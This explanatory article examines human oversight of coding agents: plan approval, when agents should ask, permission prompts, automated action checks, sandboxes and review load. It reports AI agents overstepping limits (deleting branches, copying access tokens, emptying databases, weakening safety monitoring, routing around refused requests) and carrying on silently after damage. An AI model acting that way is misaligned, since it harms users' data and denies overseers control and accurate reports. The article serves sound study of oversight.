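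Approval figures can therefore be misleading. Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit and colleagues (2024), in *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents*, report on HULA, a tool that the software company Atlassian built into Jira, its system for tracking tasks. An engineer picks a task, and the tool finds the relevant files and drafts a plan. It writes code only after the engineer has edited or approved the plan. In two months of use inside the company, the number of tasks fell at each stage:

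| Stage | Tasks |
|---|---|
| An engineer requested a plan | 663 |
| HULA produced a plan | 527 |
| The engineer approved the plan | 433 |
| HULA produced code | 376 |
| The engineer opened a pull request | 95 |
| The team merged it | 56 |

Engineers approved 82% of the plans, but only about 13% of the approved plans led to merged code. In a survey of 109 users, 41% agreed that the planned changes accurately matched the task description. Approving a plan was also the quickest way to see what code it would produce, so these results don't prove that engineers approved plans they thought were wrong. But a team can't treat its approval rate as a measure of how good the plans are.

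HULA ran on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, so its success rates are a poor guide to current agents. But the amount of written context may have affected its results. In tests without human help, it found 86% of the files that needed changing on a public benchmark, but only 30% on Atlassian's own past tasks. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including the wider range of programming languages and much shorter task descriptions at Atlassian. The median description was 75 tokens (words or pieces of words) at Atlassian and 295 in the benchmark.

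A better model can't find information that nobody wrote down. One person interviewed for WAYPOINT had seen a plan fail because of a network restriction documented deep in another team's wiki, and another said that some constraints existed only "in someone's head". A reviewer with five minutes should probably skip the list of files and read the assumptions without evidence, the choices that would be hard to reverse and the acceptance criteria, because she may know something about those that the agent couldn't have found.

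### An approved plan is not a record of the work

Some developers also use the plan after the work is finished, instead of reading the code. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) found that developers they interviewed judged the quality of an agent's output by how good its plan looked. This saves a lot of reading, but it assumes that the agent followed its plan.

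Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, tested how far agents follow plans, using 21,120 recorded attempts to fix real software bugs (an earlier version of the study had 16,991). They ran one agent program with four different language models. Here the plan was a fixed routine in the agent's standing instructions, in which the agent finds the relevant code, writes a test that reproduces the bug, fixes it and checks the fix. The researchers scored each attempt with

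$$PC = (C \times O \times F)^{1/3}$$

*C* is the share of the planned phases the agent carried out, and *O* is the share it carried out in the planned order. *F* drops below 1 if the agent adds kinds of work the plan didn't include. An agent that finds the code, fixes it and submits the result without writing tests has *C* = 0.5, *O* = 0.5 and *F* = 1, for a score of about 0.63.

The models varied widely in how closely they followed the routine, and three of the four tended to skip reproducing the bug. Removing the whole plan lowered the success rate of all four, but overall, leaving out one phase lowered it more. Part of that result comes from DeepSeek-R1, which issued malformed commands in 349 cases when the plan omitted reproducing the bug, so its failures there may be weak evidence about planning. But GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small also did only slightly worse without a plan and noticeably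 worse when the plan omitted that phase. Repeating the plan every five steps improved success across the models.

No developer had discussed any of these plans with an agent, and stronger models may cope better with gaps. Still, if the developer writes out the steps for the invoice export, she should include the tests, because the agent may treat a list without them as complete. Repeating the agreed plan at intervals may help on a long job. When the work is done, she should check the code itself against the acceptance criteria.

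An agent can be right to depart from a plan. Liu and colleagues found bugs that agents fixed only when they had no plan. The plan had made them write a test, which they got wrong and then kept trying to pass. In the invoice example, the agent might discover halfway through that the server can't write 50,000 rows in time. It should then change the plan and tell the developer.

*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool in which a person and an agent share an editable plan, assign each step to one or the other, and can revise later steps after seeing the results of earlier ones. In a laboratory study, 16 scientific researchers found it easier to steer than a chat window with the same underlying agent (median ratings of 4 and 3 out of 5), but ratings of ease of use and general usefulness did not differ significantly. With the shared plan, they spent less of the session just inspecting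 output (34%, compared with 54% with the chat window) and more of it correcting results and doing steps themselves.

These participants were exploring research literature, so the evidence for software teams is indirect. Still, several of them ran the plan one step at a time and corrected each result before anything else depended on it, and that habit seems worth copying. For the invoice export, the developer might check the function that fetches the invoices before the agent builds a button, a file format and a set of tests that rely on it.

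### When a question is worth asking

Stopping after every step would take too much of the developer's time, so the agent needs a rule for when to consult her. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research described the basic calculation in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) and used it in LookOut, a program that read incoming email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the chance *p* that the user wanted this help and used the estimate to decide whether to act, ask or do nothing.

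To choose between acting and doing nothing, the program needs a value *u* for each of four outcomes. Write *A* for acting and *G* for the case where the user wants the action, with ¬ meaning "not". The expected values are

$$EU(\text{act}) = p\,u(A,G) + (1-p)\,u(A,\neg G)$$

$$EU(\text{wait}) = p\,u(\neg A,G) + (1-p)\,u(\neg A,\neg G)$$

Let *g* be the gain from acting when the user wants the action, *u*(*A*,*G*) − *u*(¬*A*,*G*). Let *h* be the harm from acting when the user doesn't, *u*(¬*A*,¬*G*) − *u*(*A*,¬*G*). Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that acting is better when *pg* is greater than (1 − *p*)*h*, which means when *p* is above

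$$p^* = \frac{h}{g+h}$$

Asking can be added in the same way. Suppose a question costs *c*, the person answers correctly and the agent does as they say. Asking is better than acting when the expected harm it avoids, (1 − *p*)*h*, is more than *c*. It is better than doing nothing when the expected gain, *pg*, is more than *c*. So the agent should ask when

$$\frac{c}{g} < p < 1-\frac{c}{h}$$

Suppose the agent, while working on the export, notices that the invoices page displays dates in two formats, which nobody asked it to fix. Making them consistent would save the developer 30 minutes if she wants the change. If she doesn't, she would lose 60 minutes untangling it from the export. If the agent can't ask her, it should make the change only if it is at least 67% sure she wants it. If it can ask, and answering would take her 3 minutes, it should leave the dates alone if it is less than 10%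 sure, ask if it is between 10% and 95% sure, and make the change without asking if it is more than 95% sure.

Doing nothing isn't an option for the work it was told to do. The export must either include cancelled invoices or leave them out, so the agent can only choose or ask. If a wrong reading costs 60 minutes and a question costs 3, it should ask whenever its confidence is below

$$1-\frac{3}{60} = 95\%$$

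When the agent is 85% confident, guessing loses 9 minutes on average, while asking takes 3. At 97% confidence, guessing loses only 1.8 minutes on average, so asking would waste her time.

The threshold depends on when the agent asks. If the question interrupts her other work and really takes up 15 minutes of her time, the agent should ask only when its confidence is below 75%. If she is already reviewing the plan and can answer in one minute, it should ask when its confidence is below about 98%. An agent should therefore raise most of its doubts during planning, including some that wouldn't justify an interruption later.

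The agent can also reduce the time lost to a wrong guess. If it puts the rule about cancelled invoices in a single line of code and points this out in the pull request, a reviewer who disagrees can fix it in 5 minutes, and the agent needs to ask only if its confidence is below 40%. This works only if the reviewer reads the note. If she overlooks it three times in ten, and the team then loses the full 60 minutes, the average loss from a wrong guess is 21.5 minutes and the threshold rises to 86%.

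### Irreversible harm and unreliable confidence

The threshold rises quickly as mistakes become more expensive. With a three-minute question, it looks like this:

| Cost of a wrong reading | Ask when confidence is below |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 40% |
| 60 minutes | 95% |
| 300 minutes | 99% |
| 1,000 minutes | 99.7% |
| 6,000 minutes | 99.95% |

The last row might represent emailing four thousand customers by mistake. To be reasonably sure that an agent's error rate is below 0.05%, a team would need to see about 6,000 similar decisions without a mistake. Few teams will have such a record for one kind of action, so an agent's reported confidence of 99.95% is of little use. For irreversible actions, instructing the agent to always ask is safer than setting a threshold.

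Unreliable confidence estimates cause problems in ordinary decisions too. Suppose an agent reports 97% confidence when it is right only 85% of the time. With the 60-minute mistake and the 3-minute question, it goes ahead when it should ask, and loses an average of 6 minutes each time. An agent that reports 80% confidence when it is right 98% of the time asks unnecessarily, but wastes an average of only 1.8 minutes per question. Overconfidence wastes more time in this example, but the needless questions would waste more if each took 15 minutes to answer.

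A team can correct for this by comparing the agent's stated confidence with how often it was right. If the agent was wrong six of the 40 times it claimed to be more than 95% sure, the team should treat that claim as about 85% and have the agent ask.

Such a record doesn't help when the agent doesn't notice it is making a choice. An agent that never considers that an invoice can be cancelled can't report how confident it is about handling that case. Felder and his co-authors cite earlier research showing that language models ask fewer clarifying questions than people do and often leave gaps in a request unresolved. In WAYPOINT, the agent rereads its finished draft to look for assumptions it used but didn't list. A team can also keep a list of questions that have caused trouble before, such as which customers a change affects and whether it includes old records.

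The person may also answer wrongly. If that happens with probability *e*, and the agent always follows the answer, it should ask only when

$$p < 1-e-\frac{c}{h}$$

With a 5% chance of a wrong answer, the threshold for the 60-minute mistake falls from 95% to 90%. For the 1,000-minute mistake, it falls from 99.7% to 94.7%, and almost all of the remaining risk comes from the chance that the answer is wrong. One person interviewed for WAYPOINT habitually pressed "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes" when an agent asked for confirmation. An agent that always deferred to such answers could do worse than one that relied on its own reading. The agent should take an irreversible action only if its own reading and the person's answer agree.

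A well-prepared question can make a careful answer more likely. *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025) proposes that agents request human expertise with a structured document called a Consultation Request Pack. For a small question, a few lines should be enough. The agent could give the options, the one it would choose, its evidence and what would happen if that choice were wrong. The question should also go to someone who knows the answer. For example, a developer who can only guess how the finance department treats cancelled invoices may do no better than the agent.

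### Why agents stop and why people interrupt them

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, shows what happens in ordinary use. Anthropic had its model Claude classify 500,000 completed turns in Claude Code and 500,000 interruptions by users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks something or the user interrupts it. The most common reasons were:

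| Why Claude Code stopped itself | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
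| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | They had changed the requirements | 5% |

The threshold applies to only some of these stops. An agent without a password has to ask for it, however confident it is about everything else. Unclear requests and choices between approaches, which together make up almost half of the stops, are much closer to the question about cancelled invoices.

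The largest group of interruptions, in which users supply missing context, is harder to interpret. The agent may have failed to ask an obvious question, or it may have had no way of knowing that anything was missing. A high rate of interruptions doesn't necessarily mean the agent is failing either, since people who have used Claude Code for longer interrupt it more often.

Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model is somewhat aware of its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions, and that features such as plan mode may affect the figures. An agent that asked at random, but more often on hard tasks, would produce the same pattern. The figures date from late 2025 and early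 2026, and newer models may behave differently.

A team can check fairly easily whether its agent asks questions at the right times. Before each answer, the agent records what it would do without a reply. In the 3-minute and 60-minute example, questions save at least as much time as they take if at least 1 answer in 20 changes the agent's choice. If only 2 in 100 do, the agent is asking too often. To find questions the agent should have asked, the team can review its corrections to the agent's work and count how many a single question would have prevented.

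### What companies tell their models about scope

The companies that train the models also influence when an agent asks. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour, OpenAI (2025) tells the model to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intentions, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". To limit the damage from mistakes in carrying out a task, the model should control side effects, express uncertainty and stay within bounds. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, also from OpenAI, adds that agents should fill in missing details themselves while taking care over effects in the real world. For the invoice export, this would mean choosing a sensible file name without asking, but not sending test emails to real customers.

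Anthropic puts more emphasis on asking. It trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and recommends that other developers do the same with their models. The two approaches are compatible and may differ little in practice, because almost every brief is ambiguous about something, and an agent that asked about every ambiguity wouldn't be useful. A team still has to decide which ambiguities matter in its product.

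Training towards these aims doesn't guarantee that an agent will recognise the limits of its instructions. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. An agent that makes this mistake won't stop to ask, because it has already interpreted its instructions as permission.

Teams can write down some of the limits. Atlassian's *Human-in-the-loop patterns for AI agents in Jira* explains that an agent's instructions determine when it pauses during a task. It also describes an automatic rule that sorts security work before any agent starts. Low-risk, reversible fixes go to a coding agent, while severe problems and anything that touches critical infrastructure go to an engineer before anyone makes a change. This sorting doesn't depend on the coding agent recognizing that a task is beyond its ability.

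The accounting team could do something similar in its agent's instruction file. The agent would always ask before changing who can see an invoice, contacting a customer or deleting stored data. It would choose file names, layout and internal structure without asking. For anything in between, it would choose the option that is easiest to change later and list the choice at the top of the pull request.

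## Approving an agent's actions while it works

With the plan agreed, the agent starts on the invoice export. It needs invoices to test the button, and it finds connection details for two databases on the developer's laptop. It picks one and runs a command that empties the invoice table and fills it with sample data. If it picked the live database, customers have lost their invoices, and a colleague who reads the pull request an hour later will see nothing unusual in it.

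Code review can't catch a mistaken command that an agent runs, because the command was never part of the code. An agent can also read a file of passwords and leave no sign of it in the change it proposes. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, distinguish code review from approving actions. A code reviewer examines code that already exists and can come back to it later, while someone who approves an action has to predict what it will do, often in the middle of other work.

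### Damage outside the code

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. In 207 of them, someone had suffered harm or had demonstrated an attack. Overwriting files accounted for 44% of these cases, deletion for 39% and leaked secrets, such as passwords and access keys, for 17%. In 42%, the harm reached beyond the project's own folder. Among cases with a known outcome, the harm was at least partly permanent in 40% and easy to reverse in 31%.

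The agent's own account is a poor safeguard. In 68% of the incidents where a report described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened. Somebody chose to publish these incidents, so they can't show how often such incidents happen, and they probably over-represent dramatic losses.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes similar incidents inside the company. One agent deleted branches from a shared repository after misreading an instruction. Another copied an engineer's access token onto a computing cluster, and a third tried to change the structure of a live database. Each was trying to finish its task and took more initiative than the user intended.

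### Four ways to control actions

A team can ask a person to approve every action, write rules in advance, have software judge each action, or limit what any action can affect. Most products combine these methods.

| Arrangement | What decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt for every action | A person, each time | People stop reading |
| An allow-list | A rule that someone wrote earlier | It matches a command's text and ignores its effect |
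| An automated check | A language model, which may refer the action to a person | It can misjudge what the user authorised |
| A restricted environment | Fixed limits on files and network access | It blocks some useful work and leaves files inside it exposed |

A permission prompt is only as useful as the information in it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, notes that most prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. That is less than a person sees when approving a plan or a file edit. If the command runs a script, the person is also approving everything in the script.

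With an allow-list, the developer chooses commands that the tool can run without asking. A narrow rule, such as one that permits a code formatter, removes a pointless prompt at little risk. But Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of users in OpenAI's internal traffic had allowed every command that began with "python". A rule that broad lets the agent run any Python program it writes.

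Claude Code's automated check is called auto mode. In the March version, the agent could freely search and read files, and could edit files in the project folder because version control makes those edits easy to inspect. Most other actions went to a separate model, which first made a quick yes-or-no decision, tending to block when in doubt. If the model flagged an action, it reasoned in writing before making a final decision. It saw the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but mistaken justification couldn't influence it. After a block, the agent received the reason and tried to find a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person had to step in.

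A restricted environment, or sandbox, limits which files a command can change and which network addresses it can reach, whatever the command is. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex by default has no network access and can usually change only the current workspace. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that a sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use.

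Trębacz and her co-authors use an illustrative snapshot from inside OpenAI to show how a sandbox and an automated check work together. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. The check reviewed the other 720, approved 713 and refused 7. After four of the refusals the agent found another way. After the other three it stopped and asked the user, who would have had to answer 720 prompts without the check.

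### What developers say they do

In August and September 2026, Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They found 124 through social media and referrals, and 79 through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. They discarded most of the 583 submissions they received, largely because people had finished implausibly fast. The 203 respondents lived in 25 countries, though 64% were in the United States. Half used agents every day.

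Survey respondents reported how often they approved each of seven types of action without close review. The share answering "often" or "very often" ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services. Overall, 64% often approved at least one type this way.

Of the 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. So did 67% of the other developers, a difference small enough that it could easily be chance. Developers who inspected diffs, which show a change line by line, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without close review, including destructive commands and changes to production settings.

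Developers who knew about the dangers weren't more careful either. Of the 147 who had heard of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the 46 who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Something the survey didn't measure, such as working where agents do more, may lead people both to hear about incidents and to review less closely, so the result doesn't show that learning about incidents makes people careless. But it gives teams little reason to expect that a talk about past accidents will fix the problem.

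The survey relied on people's own accounts of their habits, and counted anyone who reported the habit for at least one of seven types of action. It didn't ask about allow-lists, and approving a familiar, harmless command without studying it can be sensible. Only 20% logged or audited what their agents did, which is more worrying because the rest would struggle to find out afterwards whether their quick approvals had been safe.

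Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, found a similar mixture when they interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they had become less careful over time, and 21% said they approved by default. However, 77% checked more carefully when responding to requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline instead of a preference. A tool that learns from past approvals could therefore turn approvals given under those conditions into permanent rules.

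### Why a high approval rate proves little

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) draws on usage records rather than self-reports. It reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex.

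They may well do, but the 97% can't establish it. Suppose a share *d* of requests deserve refusal. A person refuses a share *c* of those, and also refuses a share *f* of the safe ones. The overall refusal rate is

$$r = dc + (1-d)f$$

A perfect reviewer and a nearly useless one can have the same refusal rate, *r*. If 3% of requests are dangerous and the person catches every one without refusing anything safe, *r* is 3%. If only 0.1% are dangerous, and the person catches a tenth of them while refusing 3% of the safe ones for unrelated reasons, *r* is also about 3%. In both cases the person approves about 97% of requests. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it reviews, but that alone doesn't show that it is inattentive.

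The comparison with plans has the same weakness. Users often reject a plan just to ask for changes, and plans probably need changes far more often than commands need refusing. The 39% does show that users will say no when they have something to read and a reason to disagree.

Finding out what people miss requires knowing which requests were dangerous. Inserting dangerous requests on purpose lets a team measure *c* directly, and the same method works with faults planted in code.

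### One dangerous request among many

Anthropic tested whether people would approve a dangerous command, using 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but nothing dangerous ran.

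The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed. The rest of the table follows from those figures:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
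| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either a tester or auto mode could stop a command, together they would have caught 943, or 89.6%. Adding a person to the automated check therefore raises the catch rate by about half a percentage point, and that person has to answer every prompt. Testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or about 5%. They would have caught about 16 if their misses had been unrelated to auto mode's, so they did even worse than usual on these commands.

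Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's refusal rate stayed about the same. The testers' decline is consistent with habituation. However, Anthropic doesn't report whether testers were randomly assigned to see the dangerous prompt early or late, so part of the decline may reflect differences between those who reached a fiftieth prompt and those who didn't.

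The testers had nothing of their own at risk, and some may have assumed that a test environment was safe by design. A developer looking at a command aimed at her own customers' data would probably do better than 13.6%, though it is hard to say by how much. Anthropic was also testing a product it sells, and the commands were chosen to be clearly dangerous.

The most serious gap is that Anthropic doesn't report how often auto mode wrongly blocked safe commands in the experiment, since a check that blocked every command would have caught every unsafe one. The closest available figure comes from the March evaluation, in which an earlier version blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. That version also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached, but with so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

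Data from real use suggest the same. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and a language model graded the harm.

People can do much better under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant that handled email, travel and payments. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve or block each action blocked about 60% of those seven. Three differences from the tester experiment could each have helped: participants saw only 18 prompts, the prompts were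 in plain language, and more than a third of the requests deserved refusal.

In a second group, a model allowed the routine actions and referred the doubtful ones to the person. It referred all seven that overreached, and people then approved 46% of them. Referring an action protects nobody unless the person who receives it makes a good decision. A third group wrote standing rules beforehand and did worst, blocking about 40%. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which left most decisions for later. (Yan sent the last recruits only to this group, so chance didn't assign everyone.)

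### Ordinary commands aimed at the wrong thing

Clearly dangerous commands may be easier to catch than harmful ones that look routine. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the automated checks in Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks. In one, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files but doesn't say whose. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files along with the user's own, a command that looks routine and is wrong only because of who owns the files.

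The three checks approved between 54% and 93% of such out-of-scope actions, and blocked between 10% and 37% of authorised ones. The test didn't show that the checks could tell the two kinds of action apart, because they blocked both at similar rates. Replacing the checking model with a stronger one from the same company didn't reliably help. Claude Code approved fewer out-of-scope actions with the stronger model, but only because that model refused to give a verdict, which the product treats as a block.

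These results look incompatible with Anthropic's 89%, but the checks often lacked the information they needed. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request that stated the limits, such as which environment and whose files the agent could touch, and submitted the recorded actions again:

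| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, before and after | Authorised actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, none of the 384 runs produced an out-of-scope action, so the sentence stating the limits guided the agent as well as the check. But that sentence came from the benchmark's answer key and was complete by design. A developer writing her own would leave things out. The test also included only 24 out-of-scope actions by Claude Code, so that product's figures are rough.

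For the invoice export, someone could write "Use only the test database, and change only the tables you create" in a few seconds. This instruction would give both the agent and the check a reason to reject the command that emptied the live invoice table, provided they could tell which database the command would reach. Yang and colleagues found that even with clear limits, checks that saw only the command missed many attempts to cancel someone else's job, because the command identified the job by number and the owner's name appeared only in earlier output.

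### Too many prompts can leave no check at all

A permission prompt saves time on average only if

$$q \times c \times L > t$$

Here *q* is the chance that the request is harmful, *c* the chance that the person catches it, *L* the loss if they don't, and *t* the time the prompt takes. Suppose one request in 5,000 would cause a loss of 1,000 minutes, and answering a prompt takes 5 seconds. If the person catches 13.6% of harmful requests, as the testers did, each prompt prevents an average loss of 1.6 seconds. If the person catches only 5%, as the testers did after many prompts, it prevents 0.6 seconds. Both are less than the 5 seconds the prompt takes, so this is excessive supervision even before counting the interruption to other work.

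Now suppose that rules and automated checks remove the routine requests, leaving the developer with three a day, and that one in 50 of these is harmful. If she spends a minute on each and catches half of the harmful ones, each prompt prevents an average loss of 10 minutes. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why someone who checks 100 requests poorly can still check three well.

The larger problem arises when people turn the prompts off. One person Salerno and colleagues interviewed said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests". In 80 of the 290 reports Zhong and colleagues studied, the user had set the agent to run without approval. One user switched off a protection against deletion so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. People also eventually disable a sandbox if it keeps blocking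 tests or builds and each failure brings a prompt offering to run the command without restrictions.

So 25% of sessions began without checks partly because there had been so many checks before. Some of those users may have been working in disposable environments where little could go wrong, and Anthropic's figure doesn't distinguish them from people who were tired of the checks.

Defaults matter because many people never change them. Auto mode became the default on several Claude Code plans in August 2026, and by 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic's approval figures therefore describe people who mostly worked under the old default. A team that has never discussed permissions may now have an automated check that none of its members chose, and should at least find out what that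 check lets through.

### Limiting what a wrong approval can do

The day after Anthropic's announcement, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison replied in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). He agreed that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour and that auto mode is better, but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through.

Willison worried most about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent reads. A test that Anthropic commissioned from an outside company recorded no successes in 720 attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode. Willison wanted more independent confirmation, and in the meantime he preferred to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

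InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic also argues that safety depends on fixed limits on files, network access and execution, and that prompts and model-based checks aren't enough alone. The tester experiment supports this. Of the 1,053 commands, 110 got past both the testers and auto mode, and only a limit on the environment could have contained those. If the agent on the developer's laptop has no connection details for the live database, it can't empty the live invoice table, even if somebody carelessly approves the command.

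The limits need some flexibility, or people will turn them off. OpenAI lets its own Codex agents reach expected network addresses, blocks others outright and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. A sandbox still doesn't protect the files inside it. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds every change in a temporary layer until the user accepts it, and asks permission mainly for sensitive files. In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8, and the user could still reject it in the other 3. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and needed the user less. But an agent that has read a password still has it after its changes are undone, so some actions still need approval in advance.

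For those, a preview of the command's effects is more useful than the command itself. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that first runs a command in a sandbox and reports what changed. In one test, the user asked for a routine database update, but the agent's command also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed the command, but the system's automated approver blocked it because the preview showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes. The agent then made a backup and ran only the update.

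Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. In its March article, the company more bluntly called auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" in such cases. A reviewer may know things that don't appear in the command, such as that a customer is in the middle of an audit or that last night's backup failed.

The accounting team could give the agent a test database of invented invoices, withhold live passwords and limit network access to the sites it needs. An automated check, with the scope written into the task, would handle whatever falls outside those limits. The few production commands would go to a named developer, who would see the exact target, a preview of the effects and how to undo them. If she refuses a command, she should say whether she is rejecting only that command or the whole approach. After one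 practitioner in the study by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests, the agent stopped asking but carried on by another route, and he couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limits he had set.

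## Reviewing code when agents write more than people can read

The agent finishes the invoice export and opens a pull request that changes 400 lines. The colleague reviewing it has fourteen others in her queue, all from agents, as well as her own work to do. When people wrote all the code, reading a change took much less time than writing it, so reviewers could mostly keep up. Osmani (2026) observes in *Agentic Code Review* that nobody planned this balance. It ended once an agent could write a thousand lines in the time a person needs to read a paragraph. Each pull request can wait for review, but the queue may grow faster than the team can read the changes.

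### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed record of such a queue, at a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. It gave the researchers its records from January 2024 to April 2026, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

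For each developer who started using AI, He and colleagues compared the monthly number of pull requests before and after. They then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. This method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without AI. Adopters' output was flat in the months before they started, which supports the assumption but can't prove it. Comparing AI users directly with non-users would have been misleading, because the early adopters already opened far more pull requests than their colleagues.

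By April 2026 the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2. In the within-developer comparison, AI accounts for an increase of about 1.5 times. Roughly 12% came when a person first used the tools, and the rest built up with use. The true effect could be larger, because part of the rise in early 2026 affected everyone at once and the method can't identify its cause. It could also be smaller, since two stricter methods gave lower estimates that might be due to chance. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers weren't raising the count by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Reviewers therefore had both more and longer pull requests to read.

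The total number of pull requests rose 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them rose 1.5 times. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. He and colleagues call a human review substantive if it includes a written comment, and the share of pull requests with one fell from 39% to 21%. For every 100 pull requests at the start, these figures work out roughly as follows:

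| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People at the company commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that nobody reviewed rose ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. An approval without comment leaves no evidence that the reviewer read the change, though they may have read it closely and had nothing to add.

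Careful review didn't get faster either. The slowest tenth of pull requests with substantive review took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge before the surge, and at least 73 in 2026. The company's overall times recovered only because more changes skipped substantive review, some of them through a new system of AI review and automatic approval.

### What a flat revert rate can show

A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one. While human review became thinner, the share of pull requests that were reverts stayed flat or fell slightly. If the less-reviewed code had often broken something important straight away, developers would have undone more of it. This is reasonable evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which is how He and colleagues treat it.

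It is much weaker evidence about faults that people repair in other ways. A developer who finds a rounding error in the tax calculation may well write a correction instead of undoing the whole change, especially if an agent can write it in minutes. At this company, bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Without records from the company's issue tracker, He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old code or new. They also checked what developers opened in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, and bug fixes were no more likely than new features. That is mildly reassuring, but they could match this later work to the AI-written change only by repository, not by file.

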